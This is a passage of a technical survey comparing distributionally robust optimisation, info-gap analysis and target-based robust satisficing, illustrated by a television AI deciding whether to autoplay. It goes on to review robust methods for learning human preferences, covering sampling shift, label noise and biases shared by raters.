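Maximin with a fixed horizon gives the same figures, but only because each policy's value falls in a straight line as the pull rises. The two methods give different values for the bedtime reminder, which is worth 0.3 except at pulls between 0.5 and 0.7, where it is worth −0.1. With a fixed horizon of 0.4, its maximin value is 0.3 because every pull within the horizon is below 0.5. A radius of 0.4 allows a distribution in which 20% of homes stay at 0 and the other 80% move to 0.5, which lowers the average value to −0.02.

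*Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021) gives a starker case. An unknown z can be any number from 0 up, the estimate is 0, and the loss is (z − 1)². The loss is at most 1 if z is at most 1, but if only the mean of z² is limited to 1, a tiny probability of a very large z can push the expected loss towards 2.

Some homes can also be harmed even when the average outcome is good. Suppose 90% of homes have no pull and 10% have a pull of 8. The average pull is 0.8, so DRO with that radius picks autoplay and correctly guarantees an average value of 0.586. But autoplay is worth −6.614 an evening in the homes with the strong pull. Asking would have been worth −0.923 in those homes, and only slightly less than autoplay on average across all homes.

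### How data set the radius

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, centre the ambiguity set on the empirical distribution, which gives each observed sample the same weight. A grocer with records of daily demand would start from the distribution in those records. The true distribution will differ somewhat from this one, so the set's radius should be large enough to include it.

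A theorem by Fournier and Guillin shows how large that is. It requires the samples to be independent draws from the true distribution, in which very large values must also be very rare. Sim, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, give the bound for a radius r of at most 1:

P(true distribution is further than r from the samples) ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ S r^max(N, 2)).

S is the number of samples, N is the number of unknown quantities, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. To be 95% sure of covering the true distribution, the grocer sets the right-hand side to 5% and solves for the radius r. Halving the radius takes four times as many days of records with one product and 1,024 times as many with ten. However, Gao later showed that a radius shrinking in proportion to 1/√S is enough for DRO to approach the best decision.

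The constants are hard to determine in practice. Ramachandra and colleagues note that users can instead choose the radius by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on data set aside for testing. The grocer can use either method because each day ends with a demand figure.

### A target in place of a radius

A radius is an awkward thing to ask a manager for. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, ask for a target instead. Their method, target-based robust satisficing, takes a target τ and looks for the policy with the smallest k ≥ 0 such that, for every distribution P,

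τ − (expected value under P) ≤ k × W(P, reference distribution).

The expected value may fall short of the target, but by no more than k for each unit of distance between the true and reference distributions. Long and colleagues call the smallest such k the policy's *fragility*. A policy that meets the target under every distribution has a fragility of 0. A policy that misses the target even under the reference distribution has infinite fragility, because the distance there is zero, so no finite k allows any shortfall.

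Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, show why a target can be easier to specify than a set of plausible distributions. People with type 1 diabetes choose an insulin dose after estimating the carbohydrate in a meal, and their estimates are often wrong. Using DRO would require someone to describe the plausible distributions of these errors, whereas a target only requires a safe range of blood glucose, which doctors already set.

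The two methods are easy to confuse because both are called "robust satisficing". Schwartz and colleagues, including Ben-Haim, had already used the term for the info-gap rule in 2011, and Sim and colleagues, and Saday and colleagues, present the newer method as a continuation of that work. Both methods start with a target level of performance that counts as good enough. Ben-Haim's method maximises the distance at which a policy first fails to meet the target, while the newer one minimises how fast a policy can fall below the target as the distance grows.

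### Three answers for one television

In the television example, the condition on distributions reduces to a condition on single pulls. A distribution could place every home at the same b, so the inequality has to hold at each b separately, and if it does, it also holds for any mixture. The k for each policy is therefore the smallest one for which the policy's value never falls below τ − k|b|.

Autoplay loses 1 for each unit of pull. When b has no upper limit, any k below 1 fails once b is large enough, however low the target. Since k = 1 is enough for every target up to 1.386, autoplay's fragility is 1 for those targets. Asking loses 0.2 per unit, so its fragility is 0.2 for every target up to 0.677. Each option's fragility is infinite for targets above its limit. Doing nothing has a fragility of 0 if the target is 0 or less and infinite fragility otherwise.

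| Method | What the designer supplies | Autoplay | Asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | Radius of 0.5 | Worst average 0.886 | Worst average 0.577 | Autoplay |
| DRO | Radius of 2 | Worst average −0.614 | Worst average 0.277 | Asking |
| Info-gap analysis | Requirement of 0.6 | Robustness 0.786 | Robustness 0.386 | Autoplay |
| Target-based method | Target of 0.6 | Fragility 1 | Fragility 0.2 | Asking |

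Info-gap analysis and the target-based method choose opposite policies when both start from 0.6. Both choose asking when the starting number is between 0 and 0.5, and both choose autoplay when it is between 0.677 and 1.386. They disagree between 0.5 and 0.677, and the shortfalls at different pulls explain why.

| True b | Shortfall from 0.6 under autoplay | Shortfall from 0.6 under asking |
|---|---|---|
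| 0.5 | None | 0.023 |
| 0.886 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.214 | 0.323 |
| 10 | 9.214 | 1.923 |

Asking starts to miss the requirement at a pull of 0.386, but only by a little. Autoplay meets it until 0.786, then gets worse five times as fast. Info-gap analysis compares the policies only by where they start to miss, while the target-based method compares how fast they get worse. The target-based method therefore accounts for how bad a failure can be, which matters more to someone who wants to limit harm.

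The right choice depends on how the viewer values outcomes below 0.6. If they are all equally useless to the viewer, the viewer should prefer autoplay, as long as the pull is probably small. But a viewer who minds a wretched evening more than a slightly disappointing one should prefer asking.

In this example, Ben-Haim's *cost of robustness* is the same quantity as k, which is 1 for autoplay and 0.2 for asking. So an info-gap analyst who draws the curves already has the information that the target-based method uses, but it is in the slopes of the curves rather than in the ranking.

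The target-based method also avoids the omission that Sniedovich criticized, because it covers pulls of every size. At a target of 0, the bedtime reminder has a fragility of 0.2, since its worst shortfall is 0.1 at a pull of 0.5. This ranks it equal to asking and well ahead of autoplay, while info-gap analysis ranks it behind both.

Because the method considers pulls of every size, the largest conceivable ones can decide the result. If somebody could show that no pull exceeds 0.8, then at a target of 0.6 the fragility of autoplay would drop from 1 to 0.017, while the fragility of asking would drop only from 0.2 to 0.103, so the method would switch to autoplay. With a limit of 2, it would still choose asking. Info-gap robustness is the same in all these cases. The designer does not have to choose a radius but may still have to say how strong a pull could possibly be.

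### The radius behind a target

Sim and colleagues prove that for any DRO radius, there is a target at which the target-based method makes the same decision as DRO. For the television, targets above 0.677 correspond to radii below 0.886, where both methods choose autoplay. Positive targets up to 0.677 correspond to radii from 0.886 to 3.386, where both choose asking. A designer who enters a target of 0.6 has in effect decided, perhaps without realising it, to guard against an average pull of at least 0.886.

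This makes the usual advice on setting the target risky. Users commonly set it a little below the best value that the reference distribution predicts, which for the television is 1.386. With a target 10% lower, at 1.248, the method chooses autoplay, and it keeps doing so until the designer is willing to give up more than half of the predicted value. Sim and colleagues suggest a margin based on how much the predicted rewards vary from sample to sample, but when the AI places every home at b = 0, the predictions don't vary, so the margin is zero. Both ways of setting the target rely on the human model whose accuracy is in doubt.

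A small change in the target can also abruptly change the method's choice. At a target of 0.677 it picks asking, even though the slightest pull will make asking miss the target. At 0.68 asking becomes infeasible, and the method switches to a policy five times as fragile. Someone who raises the target slightly, meaning to demand more on the viewer's behalf, exposes the viewer to much more harm.

With a radius of 0.5, DRO guarantees at least 0.886 from autoplay if the average pull is within 0.5, and guarantees nothing otherwise. The target-based method guarantees at least 0.6 − 0.2|b| from asking for any b, so the guaranteed value falls as |b| grows. It is 0.2 if b is 2 and −1.4 if b is 10. Saday and colleagues likewise note that their algorithm cannot control its total shortfall from the target if the truth may be arbitrarily far from the reference distribution.

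### More evenings do not shrink the set

The best argument for DRO over info-gap analysis is that data can justify DRO's radius. This works for the grocer, whose samples measure demand, the unknown that matters. But in the television example the samples are choices, which reveal only the sum Δ + b, not Δ and b separately.

After 100 evenings, the AI knows that sum to within about 0.5 with 95% confidence, and after ten years to within about 0.08. Neither figure justifies a smaller radius for b, because the AI has no sample of b.

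If a careless designer took the 0.08 as the radius for b, DRO would select autoplay and guarantee the viewer at least 1.3, but with a true pull of 2 the viewer would get −0.614. Each further year of records would shrink the radius and make the guarantee seem more certain without making it more accurate.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) is a legitimate application of DRO to choices. It infers a decision-maker's objectives from noisy decisions and draws its ambiguity set around the distribution of those decisions. Data can calibrate the set because the observed decisions are samples from that distribution. The set protects the inference against a short or unrepresentative record, but not against a bias like the television's pull, because a biased viewer and an unbiased one can have the same distribution of decisions.

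Cross-validation fails for the same reason. To compare two radii on held-out evenings, the AI would need to know how good those evenings were for the viewer. It could score them with its inferred reward function, but then autoplay would score highest every time.

### What the statistics add

Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, supplied the theory that the target-based method had lacked. They work with losses, where lower is better, and set the target at 1 + δ times the smallest average loss achievable on the data. Let L be the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the unknown changes, and r the radius that contains the true distribution with the chosen confidence. They prove that, with that confidence,

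excess loss ≤ δ × (lowest achievable loss) + (2 + δ) × L × r.

The excess loss is how much worse the chosen decision does than the best possible one. If users apply the decision in a new setting whose true distribution is a distance s from the one that produced the data, r + s replaces r, and the excess is measured against the lowest loss achievable in the new setting. The damage therefore grows only in proportion to the shift. Li and colleagues also give a two-sided interval for the best achievable loss, whereas Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn had given only an upper limit for DRO.

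When the human model may be wrong, s is the important term. A small error in the model can do only a little damage. But in the television example, s is the size of the pull, which the theorem does not supply.

In simulated regression problems, Li and colleagues found that the target-based method beat ordinary fitting when samples were few or the shift was large, but made little difference when the shift was small. It did about as well as DRO when both used their best settings, but DRO was much more sensitive to the choice of setting. With a setting within 15% of the best, the error under DRO could rise to 0.30, while under the target-based method it stayed near 0.125.

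A target is easier to set than a radius, which is useful in practice but shows less about robustness than it may seem to. In these problems, each target corresponds to a radius that produces exactly the same fitted model, so robust satisficing and distributionally robust optimization offer the same choices. A parameter that is easier to set helps someone who can check the result against data.

### Newer versions in 2026

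Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, use *conformal prediction* to attach probabilities to the target-based method. This technique measures how wrong a forecast tends to be without assuming anything about how the errors are distributed. It starts with any forecasting program and a set of past cases that the program was not trained on. Each case gets a score for how far the forecast was from what happened. With 99 such cases, the next error has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest score. The only assumption is that the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning roughly that it could have come anywhere in the sequence.

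They then measure fragility in units of this score. When the forecast is a single number and the score is an ordinary distance, the condition on each policy is the same as the one for the television. The new part is a guarantee that, with at least 95% probability, the outcome will miss the target by at most k times the 95% limit.

Suppose somebody had measured the pull for 99 other viewers and the 95th smallest was 2. At a target of 0.6, asking would then, with 95% probability, fall short by at most 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for a new viewer, who would get at least 0.2. A designer worried about harm would like to make this statement, but it needs 99 measured pulls. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on problems such as stocking an online grocery, where true demand becomes known soon after the forecast.

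Even if the pulls were measured, the 95% guarantee would hold only on average over viewers. A method could meet it while failing almost everyone in a small group, such as people who sleep badly and feel the pull most. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs that no useful method can guarantee 95% for every kind of case without further assumptions about the data.

*Iterative Robust Satisficing* applies the target-based method to neural networks. It trains a network to reach a set level of performance on its training distribution while minimizing fragility. Across several kinds of shift, this improved results for minority groups and for the worst-off group without lowering overall accuracy, and each training step took about as much computation as an ordinary one. The tests included image classification, where the researchers could check results against correct labels. Other researchers have applied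 DRO to learned human preferences, where the labels are people's judgements.

*From Optimization to Satisficing* (Ma, Lu and Long, 2026) shows that the choice between these methods also affects the people on the other side of the decision, in this case buyers. It studies a seller who does not know how much buyers are willing to pay and has only a reference distribution. The seller maximises worst-case revenue under DRO and minimises the fragility of a revenue target under the target-based method. Both methods draw the price at random from a similar family of distributions, and for certain pairs of radius and target they use the same distribution.

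In one of the paper's examples, half the buyers would pay up to $0.25, 30% up to $0.50 and the rest up to $0.75. The seller doesn't know this, treats every value from $0 to $1 as equally likely, and aims to earn $0.20 per buyer. The least fragile fixed price, $0.40, shuts out the half who would pay at most $0.25, while the least fragile random price gives each of them a 30.7% chance to buy.

Ma and colleagues prove that buyers gain more under the target-based method than under DRO for a broad class of reference distributions. In their simulations, the target-based method earned the seller more revenue when most buyers valued the product little or when plentiful data left little ambiguity, and DRO earned more in the other cases. The advantage under low ambiguity is slightly awkward for a method meant to handle ambiguity. The buyers' gain was a side effect, since the target was the seller's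 revenue. An AI whose target was viewing hours could meet it with very low fragility without benefiting viewers.

### Doubt that depends on the data

Kuhn and colleagues describe how the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted methods from control engineering to design policies that do well across a range of possible model errors. In Hansen and Sargent's approach, an imaginary opponent may replace the reference distribution with a worse one but incurs a penalty proportional to the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between them. The designer fixes the penalty rate, meaning the penalty per unit of relative entropy, and finds the policy with the best result. The target-based method instead fixes the result and finds the lowest penalty rate at which some policy can still achieve it.

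Relative entropy is a poor measure for the television example as it stands. If the reference distribution assigns probability 1 to b = 0, any distribution that allows another value is infinitely far from it, so the opponent can never choose one. The AI would guard against no other value of b and would choose autoplay.

The designer could avoid this by spreading the reference distribution out, for example as a bell curve centred on 0. To move the average pull to 0.886, where asking overtakes autoplay, the opponent then needs 0.39 units of relative entropy if the standard deviation is 1, and 1.57 if it is 0.5. The viewer's protection therefore depends on how uncertain about b the designer claimed to be at the start, and that claim can't be corrected from the viewing record.

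Hansen and Sargent have a sensible way to set the penalty in economics. They consider only alternative models that would be hard to distinguish from the reference model with the data at hand, since an economist would have noticed a larger error. This keeps the opponent within reasonable limits for a model of inflation, but it sets no limit for the television, because we can't use the viewing record to distinguish any value of b from b = 0.

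In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025), Giacomo Lanzani lets an agent's doubt about its models change with experience. The agent has several models and fears that none of them is right. It compares how well its best model fits past observations with how well an unrestricted description of the data would fit them. It becomes more cautious if the gap is large, and its concern fades if the gap is small. In the long run, the agent may act like an ordinary maximiser of expected value, like Hansen and Sargent's cautious planner, or like someone using maximin. Its behaviour depends on whether its models are wrong and on how quickly it becomes cautious when they can't explain the evidence.

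This design is appealing because the AI would trust its model of the human for as long as the model worked. But the television's model fits the viewing record perfectly even when it is wrong about what the viewer wants. The AI's concern about model error would therefore fall to zero, and it would settle on autoplay whether b was 0 or 2.

The AI would become more cautious only if its model began to predict badly. Suppose that b is 2 and the whole pull comes from the countdown. If the AI turned the countdown off for a month, its model would still predict that the viewer would watch on 80% of evenings, but the viewer would watch on only 35%.

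## Robust methods tested on learned human preferences

Several research groups have tested robust methods on systems that learn what people prefer. Most of these methods guard against unfamiliar questions or careless raters. Only a few address a bias that all the raters share, the kind of error that makes autoplay harmful in the television example.

### Planning for the worst reward function

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Umar Syed and Robert Schapire considered a machine that learns a task by watching an expert. They assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and safety, with unknown weights. Their algorithm treats learning as a game in which an opponent picks the weights that make the machine do worst relative to the expert. The resulting policy does about as well as the expert or better, whatever the weights. This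 guarantee offers little protection if the expert is biased, since a television that did as well as the viewer's own choices could still show too many episodes.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik, in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), assign a probability to each reward function that might explain the expert's behaviour. The designer can then balance average performance against performance under the worst few per cent of those reward functions. But the probabilities come from a model of the human. If that model has no term for bias, even the worst few per cent would put the episode's value close to 1.386 after a long viewing record.

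*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers every reward function that the feedback allows, without assigning probabilities to them. It picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss, but notes that this loss may still be too large to accept. The designer must then collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

### Three kinds of error in human comparisons

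Suppose a company trains a language model on raters' comparisons between pairs of answers. The comparisons can mislead it in three ways:

- **Sampling shift:** the questions or raters differ from those the model will meet later. The raters may be students asking about homework, while the users are pensioners asking about medicines.
- **Label noise:** raters sometimes click the wrong answer at random.
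- **Shared bias:** all the raters lean the same way for a bad reason, such as preferring long answers that are no better than short ones.

A method that helps with one of these errors can do nothing about another, or make it worse.

### Training on the hardest comparisons

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, address sampling shift. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution within a *total variation distance* ρ of the training data, which means that one could reach it by moving at most a share ρ of the probability. Their algorithm for training a reward model works as follows:

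1. Draw a small batch of comparisons and give them equal weights.
2. Calculate the loss on each, log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one.
3. Move up to a share ρ of the total weight from the comparisons with the smallest losses to the one with the largest.
4. Adjust the reward model to reduce the weighted loss.
5. Repeat with new batches, and keep the best version found.

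For example, suppose a batch has five comparisons and ρ = 0.2. The model scores the preferred answer higher in four of them, by 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and lower by 1 in the fifth. The algorithm moves all the weight from the easiest comparison to the fifth, which then counts for 40% instead of 20%. The batch's loss rises from 0.49 to 0.72, most of it from the comparison the model gets wrong.

The extra weight helps if the fifth comparison represents a kind of question that is rare in training but common among users. If the comparison is a misclick, the algorithm doubles the influence of a mistake. If the raters share a taste for long answers, the hardest comparisons may be those in which a short answer won, so the extra weight could weaken the bias a little. But where every rater chose the longer answer, there is no such comparison to reweight.

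The researchers trained a reward model with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

| Radius ρ | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

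The best average gain, 0.6 points, is about as large as the standard errors. Accuracy on reasoning improved more, but Mandal and colleagues say it is not clear why robustness should help there. With a large radius, ρ = 1, the algorithm can put nearly all of a batch's weight on one comparison, and average accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

They also made a robust version of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. On MT Bench, a dataset the model had not trained on, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at the best radius. But accuracy also rose from 60.9% to as much as 64.5% on test comparisons from the same source as the training data, where there was no shift, so robustness to shift can't be the whole explanation for the gains.

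### When the users want something else

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) guards against differences between users' preferences and the raters'. One version uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to bound how far the two can differ. It weights each comparison in proportion to exp((its loss − the average loss)/τ), so a smaller τ concentrates training on the comparisons with the highest loss. The other version uses Wasserstein distance and penalises the model when small changes to the examples would greatly change its loss.

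In one test, researchers trained a small language model on preferences that mostly favoured fearful text, then graded it by preferences that increasingly favoured angry text. Ordinary DPO did best near the original mixture but much worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions held steady. In tests of larger models on standard benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions rose from 0.55 to 0.74 with the Kullback–Leibler version. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.03 to 0.24 in mathematics but fell from 0.44 to 0.34 on multi-step reasoning problems.

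Reward models supplied the preferences in all these tests, so the tests provide no direct evidence about people. The benchmark gains are also little evidence of whether the models suited users with different tastes, since a mathematics problem has the same answer for everyone. The proven bound on the error in the model's parameters shrinks more slowly with data for the robust versions than for ordinary DPO. Halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons for the robust versions and roughly four times as many for ordinary DPO.

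*TPO* (2026) covers more kinds of shift at once. Its ambiguity set allows changes in the proportions of different groups, the questions each group asks, and the preferences each group expresses about a given pair of answers. A shared bias could count as one more shift, from what raters choose to what users would endorse on reflection, but we can't tell from the raters' choices how large the set must be to include it. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels as a limitation of robust DPO.

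### Correcting random mistakes

Other methods address label noise. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues describe one by Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), which assumes that a known fraction ε of the labels are the wrong way round. In that case,

observed rate = (1 − ε) × true rate + ε × (1 − true rate).

Suppose the labels favor the long answer 80% of the time, and 10% of labels have been flipped at random. The true rate is (0.8 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2) = 87.5%. Random mistakes make a preference look weaker than it is, so correcting for them makes the estimated preference stronger.

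Correcting for noise moves the estimate in the wrong direction if the raters share a bias towards long answers. In the television example, the same correction would raise the inferred Δ from 1.386 to 1.946 and make autoplay look even better. The AI can't tell from the 80% figure whether to adjust it up for noise or down for bias.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) doesn't need a known flip rate. It treats the questions and answers as reliable and guards only against errors in the preferences, on the grounds that more data will resolve uncertainty about the questions and answers but probably not about the preferences. The television case has the same problem, though the paper addresses noise and shifts in general.

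### Pessimistic reward models

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model pessimistic so that it overrates fewer answers. They start with an ordinary reward model and let it pick the best of several sampled answers to each question. They then adjust it to minimise

(score of its picks − score of reference answers) + weight × error in predicting the raters' comparisons.

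The first part lowers the scores of answers that the model favours. The second part keeps the scores from falling so low that they no longer fit the comparison data. An answer therefore keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it.

On a dataset of summaries, picking answers with the pessimistic model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. The method guards against overestimates caused by raters comparing too few answers. It would not correct a bias that the raters share, because the pessimistic model still has to predict their biased comparisons.

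*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) is pessimistic in another way. It jointly estimates the reward and how reliable raters are in different contexts, then picks the answer with the best lower confidence bound. This lets β vary, but a rater who always gives in to the same bias is very consistent and can therefore look highly reliable.

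### Evidence that raters share biases

Small shared biases can have large effects. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's state can bias judgements in a consistent direction, and that raters who work under the same conditions can share the bias. Its example is a preference that moves from 50% to 53%. In the Boltzmann-rational model, this adds ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12 to the favoured answer's reward. Training multiplies that answer's odds by exp(0.12/c), where c is the strength of the usual penalty for departing from the original model. If c is 0.1 and the two answers started out equally likely, the trained model will give the favoured one about 77% of the time.

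*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two real datasets was biased in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These figures show how much the results depend on the choice of raters, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, because the remaining raters could still share a bias.

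A more varied dataset would not necessarily help. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a bias towards answers that agree with the user's stated view. This bias favours opposite answers for users on opposite sides of a debate, so a reward model can learn to reward agreement even from data that cover both sides equally.

### Letting the raters be wrong by a fixed amount

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, let the human model itself vary. They assume that the ideal probability of preferring one answer to another lies within ρ of the observed one, for every question and pair of answers. They then train against the worst case in that range. For each pair, let h be how much training has changed the model's log-odds between the two answers. The losses for the two possible labels differ by c|h|, where c is the same kind of penalty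 strength as before, so an opponent who can move the probability by ρ adds ρc|h| to the loss. Averaged over the pairs, this gives

robust loss = ordinary loss + ρc × average |h|.

The method therefore penalises the language model for learning strong preferences from the raters.

In the television example, such a penalty can make the AI doubt that the viewer likes the episode but can never make it conclude that bed is better. If the AI treats the viewing rate of 80% as uncertain by ρ = 0.1, its robust estimate of Δ is 0.847, the value for a rate of 70%. Above ρ ≈ 0.178 the estimate drops below 0.5 and the AI asks instead of switching on autoplay, which is the right choice if b = 2. From ρ = 0.3 upwards the estimate stays at zero, so the AI would still ask if b were 4, although asking would then do slight harm.

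Li, Gaur and Aggarwal tested the method on a simulated bias shared by all raters. The raters favoured a redundant style, but only when it conflicted with true quality, and the bias changed their choices by at most 7.5 percentage points. The model had seven adjustable parameters and chose among 12 fixed answers to each question. The table gives the model's loss under unbiased raters and under the worst raters in the allowed range. The last row follows from the formula for the loss.

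| Training method | Loss, unbiased raters | Loss, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6923 | 0.6960 |
| Robust | 0.6931 | 0.6932 |
| Standard penalty for departing from the original model | 0.6930 | 0.6933 |
| No training | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |

The robust model did better than the ordinary one in the worst case, but so did a model that ignored the raters completely. The robust model's average |h| was 0.0025, compared with 0.49 after ordinary training, so it had learned almost nothing. The familiar penalty did nearly as well. To keep the true reward from falling by more than 0.001, the researchers had to cut the radius to a fortieth of the real error. They knew the size of that error because they had created it, and they acknowledge that nobody would know it in real applications.

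### Recognising the bias

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* draws on outside knowledge about bias by using a language model to estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a bias. The researchers built training data from questions designed to provoke 29 known biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, and made the biased answer win three times out of four.

A model trained on these data with a fixed β gave the right answer 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. With β adjusted by the judge, it gave the right answer 67.6% of the time. Lowering β weakens a biased label without correcting it, so the method depends on having some sound labels. Here a quarter of the labels were sound, and they outweigh the biased ones once β for the biased labels is less than a third of β for the sound ones. The experiment did not test the case where every label is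 biased, in which lowering β would leave no sound labels to outweigh the biased ones.

The result also depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. Accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time. A judge trained on human writing may share some of the blind spots of the people who wrote it. The judge also supplies the normative assumption about what counts as a mistake, and the researchers acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

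*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) instead builds a known bias into the human model. It uses prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses differently from gains, in place of the assumption that people average over uncertain outcomes. The paper compares the two assumptions on a simulated robot navigation task and leaves tests with people to future work.

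| Method | Main target | Test against a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Sampling shift | None |
| Xu, Vemuri and colleagues | Sampling shift, including changed preferences | None |
| Xu, Kang and colleagues | Overrated answers | None |
| Li, Gaur and Aggarwal | Any error in the preferences up to a set size | Simulated raters |
| *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* | Biases that a judge can recognise | Constructed labels |

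In both tests against a shared bias, the researchers knew the right answers and created the bias themselves instead of using real raters' mistakes.

### Satisficing methods

There seems to be no published info-gap study of preferences learned from people, and no test of target-based robust satisficing on such preferences. The nearest work uses targets for other purposes. In *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) extended the target-based method to Markov decision processes with uncertain parameters. They report average and percentile performance that is competitive with other models, but their uncertainty is about the process, not about what somebody wants. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies a similar idea to searching for good inputs to an unknown function while an adversary disturbs them.

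*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models by maximising one objective while keeping others above set thresholds. A company could use this method to get the most helpful answer that is harmless enough. The thresholds apply to scores from reward models, so an answer could pass because its score is biased. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces the overrating of answers.

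The results for judge-adjusted β allow a rough info-gap comparison, with the share of biased labels as the horizon of uncertainty:

| Share of biased labels | Correct answers, fixed β | Correct answers, judge-adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 75% | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 83% | 1.8% | 53.5% |

If the requirement is 60% correct answers, the adjusted method still meets it when three quarters of the labels are biased, but not when five sixths are. The fixed method already fails when half are. A company could estimate this horizon, the share of biased labels, by having experts recheck a sample, whereas it could not estimate the pull of a television this way. The estimate would be only as good as the experts' ability to spot the bias.

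## What a guarantee against harm would have to assume

The designer of a television's AI has no sample of pulls to check, so any guarantee that robust satisficing will keep the viewer from harm must rest on an argument, which needs five premises.

### The argument

Suppose the designer has chosen a requirement V, an info-gap model U(h) of the errors in the human model, and a policy whose computed robustness is ĥ.

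1. The designer can judge whether an outcome meets the requirement without relying on the human model in doubt.
2. The info-gap model contains the true person at some horizon. Call the smallest such horizon h*.
3. The actual error, h*, is no larger than ĥ.
4. The policy does not change the person in a way that pushes h* above ĥ.
5. The designer has computed the worst case correctly, so the policy meets the requirement for every possible person in U(ĥ).

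Therefore, the policy meets the requirement for this person.

The conclusion follows because the sets are nested. A person in U(h*) is also in every larger set, including U(ĥ), and by premise 4 remains there once the policy is running. The policy meets the requirement for everyone in U(ĥ), including this person. By premise 1, this is the real requirement, not a distorted version calculated by the AI. With V = 0, the viewer ends up no worse off than if the AI had done nothing.

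A guarantee that depends on five premises can be much less certain than each premise alone. If a designer is 90% sure of each, the probability that all five hold could be as low as 50%, or about 59% if they are independent. If any premise fails, the viewer may still be unharmed, but the guarantee no longer applies.

### Judging the requirement

A requirement stated in the AI's inferred reward breaks the first premise, because autoplay scores 1.386 whatever the pull is. The best repair is to require something observable, such as having the television off by midnight on at least six nights out of seven, or 85.7% of nights. If the AI predicts that asking will achieve this on 95% of nights, the prediction can be too high by 9.3 percentage points before asking fails. After a trial of 140 nights in which the television was off by midnight on 133, the designer would know the true rate to within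 about 4 points, assuming that the nights are independent and the viewer's habits stay the same. The designer would then have evidence that the error is smaller than the robustness. But the guarantee is only against late nights, and somebody still has to judge that these are the harm worth preventing.

### Families that leave the person out

Whether an info-gap model contains the true person depends on which errors the designer allows for. Suppose the designer trusts the Boltzmann-rational model and allows only β to be wrong. Every viewer in the model who watches on 80% of evenings then has a positive Δ, so at V = 0 the robustness of autoplay is unlimited. But a real viewer with a pull of 2 loses 0.614 an evening. No horizon includes this viewer, because a larger horizon adds only other values of β, never a pull.

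If the designer lets b vary instead, the model includes the same viewer at h = 2, and the robustness of autoplay drops to 1.386. The designer can't tell from the viewer's behaviour which family to use. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness requires that the person never behave in a way the assumed model makes impossible. A viewer choosing between an episode and bed can hardly break that rule, since the Boltzmann-rational model can produce any viewing rate between 0 and 100%.

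The premise that the family contains the real person is stricter than necessary. The family only has to contain somebody for whom the policy turns out no better than it does for the real person. The viewer who thinks of bed on only 30% of evenings feels no pull, so the model describes them wrongly. But autoplay is worth the same to them as to a viewer with a pull of 2.08, so a guarantee that covers that pull covers them too.

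*Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, a forum post by a researcher at MIRI, treats robustness as doing well against every adversary with limited power to deceive. A reader of the post objected that describing the right class of adversaries may be hardly any easier than describing the right class of utility functions. The objection applies here too, because a designer who forgot about bias when choosing a human model can forget it again when listing the ways that model might be wrong.

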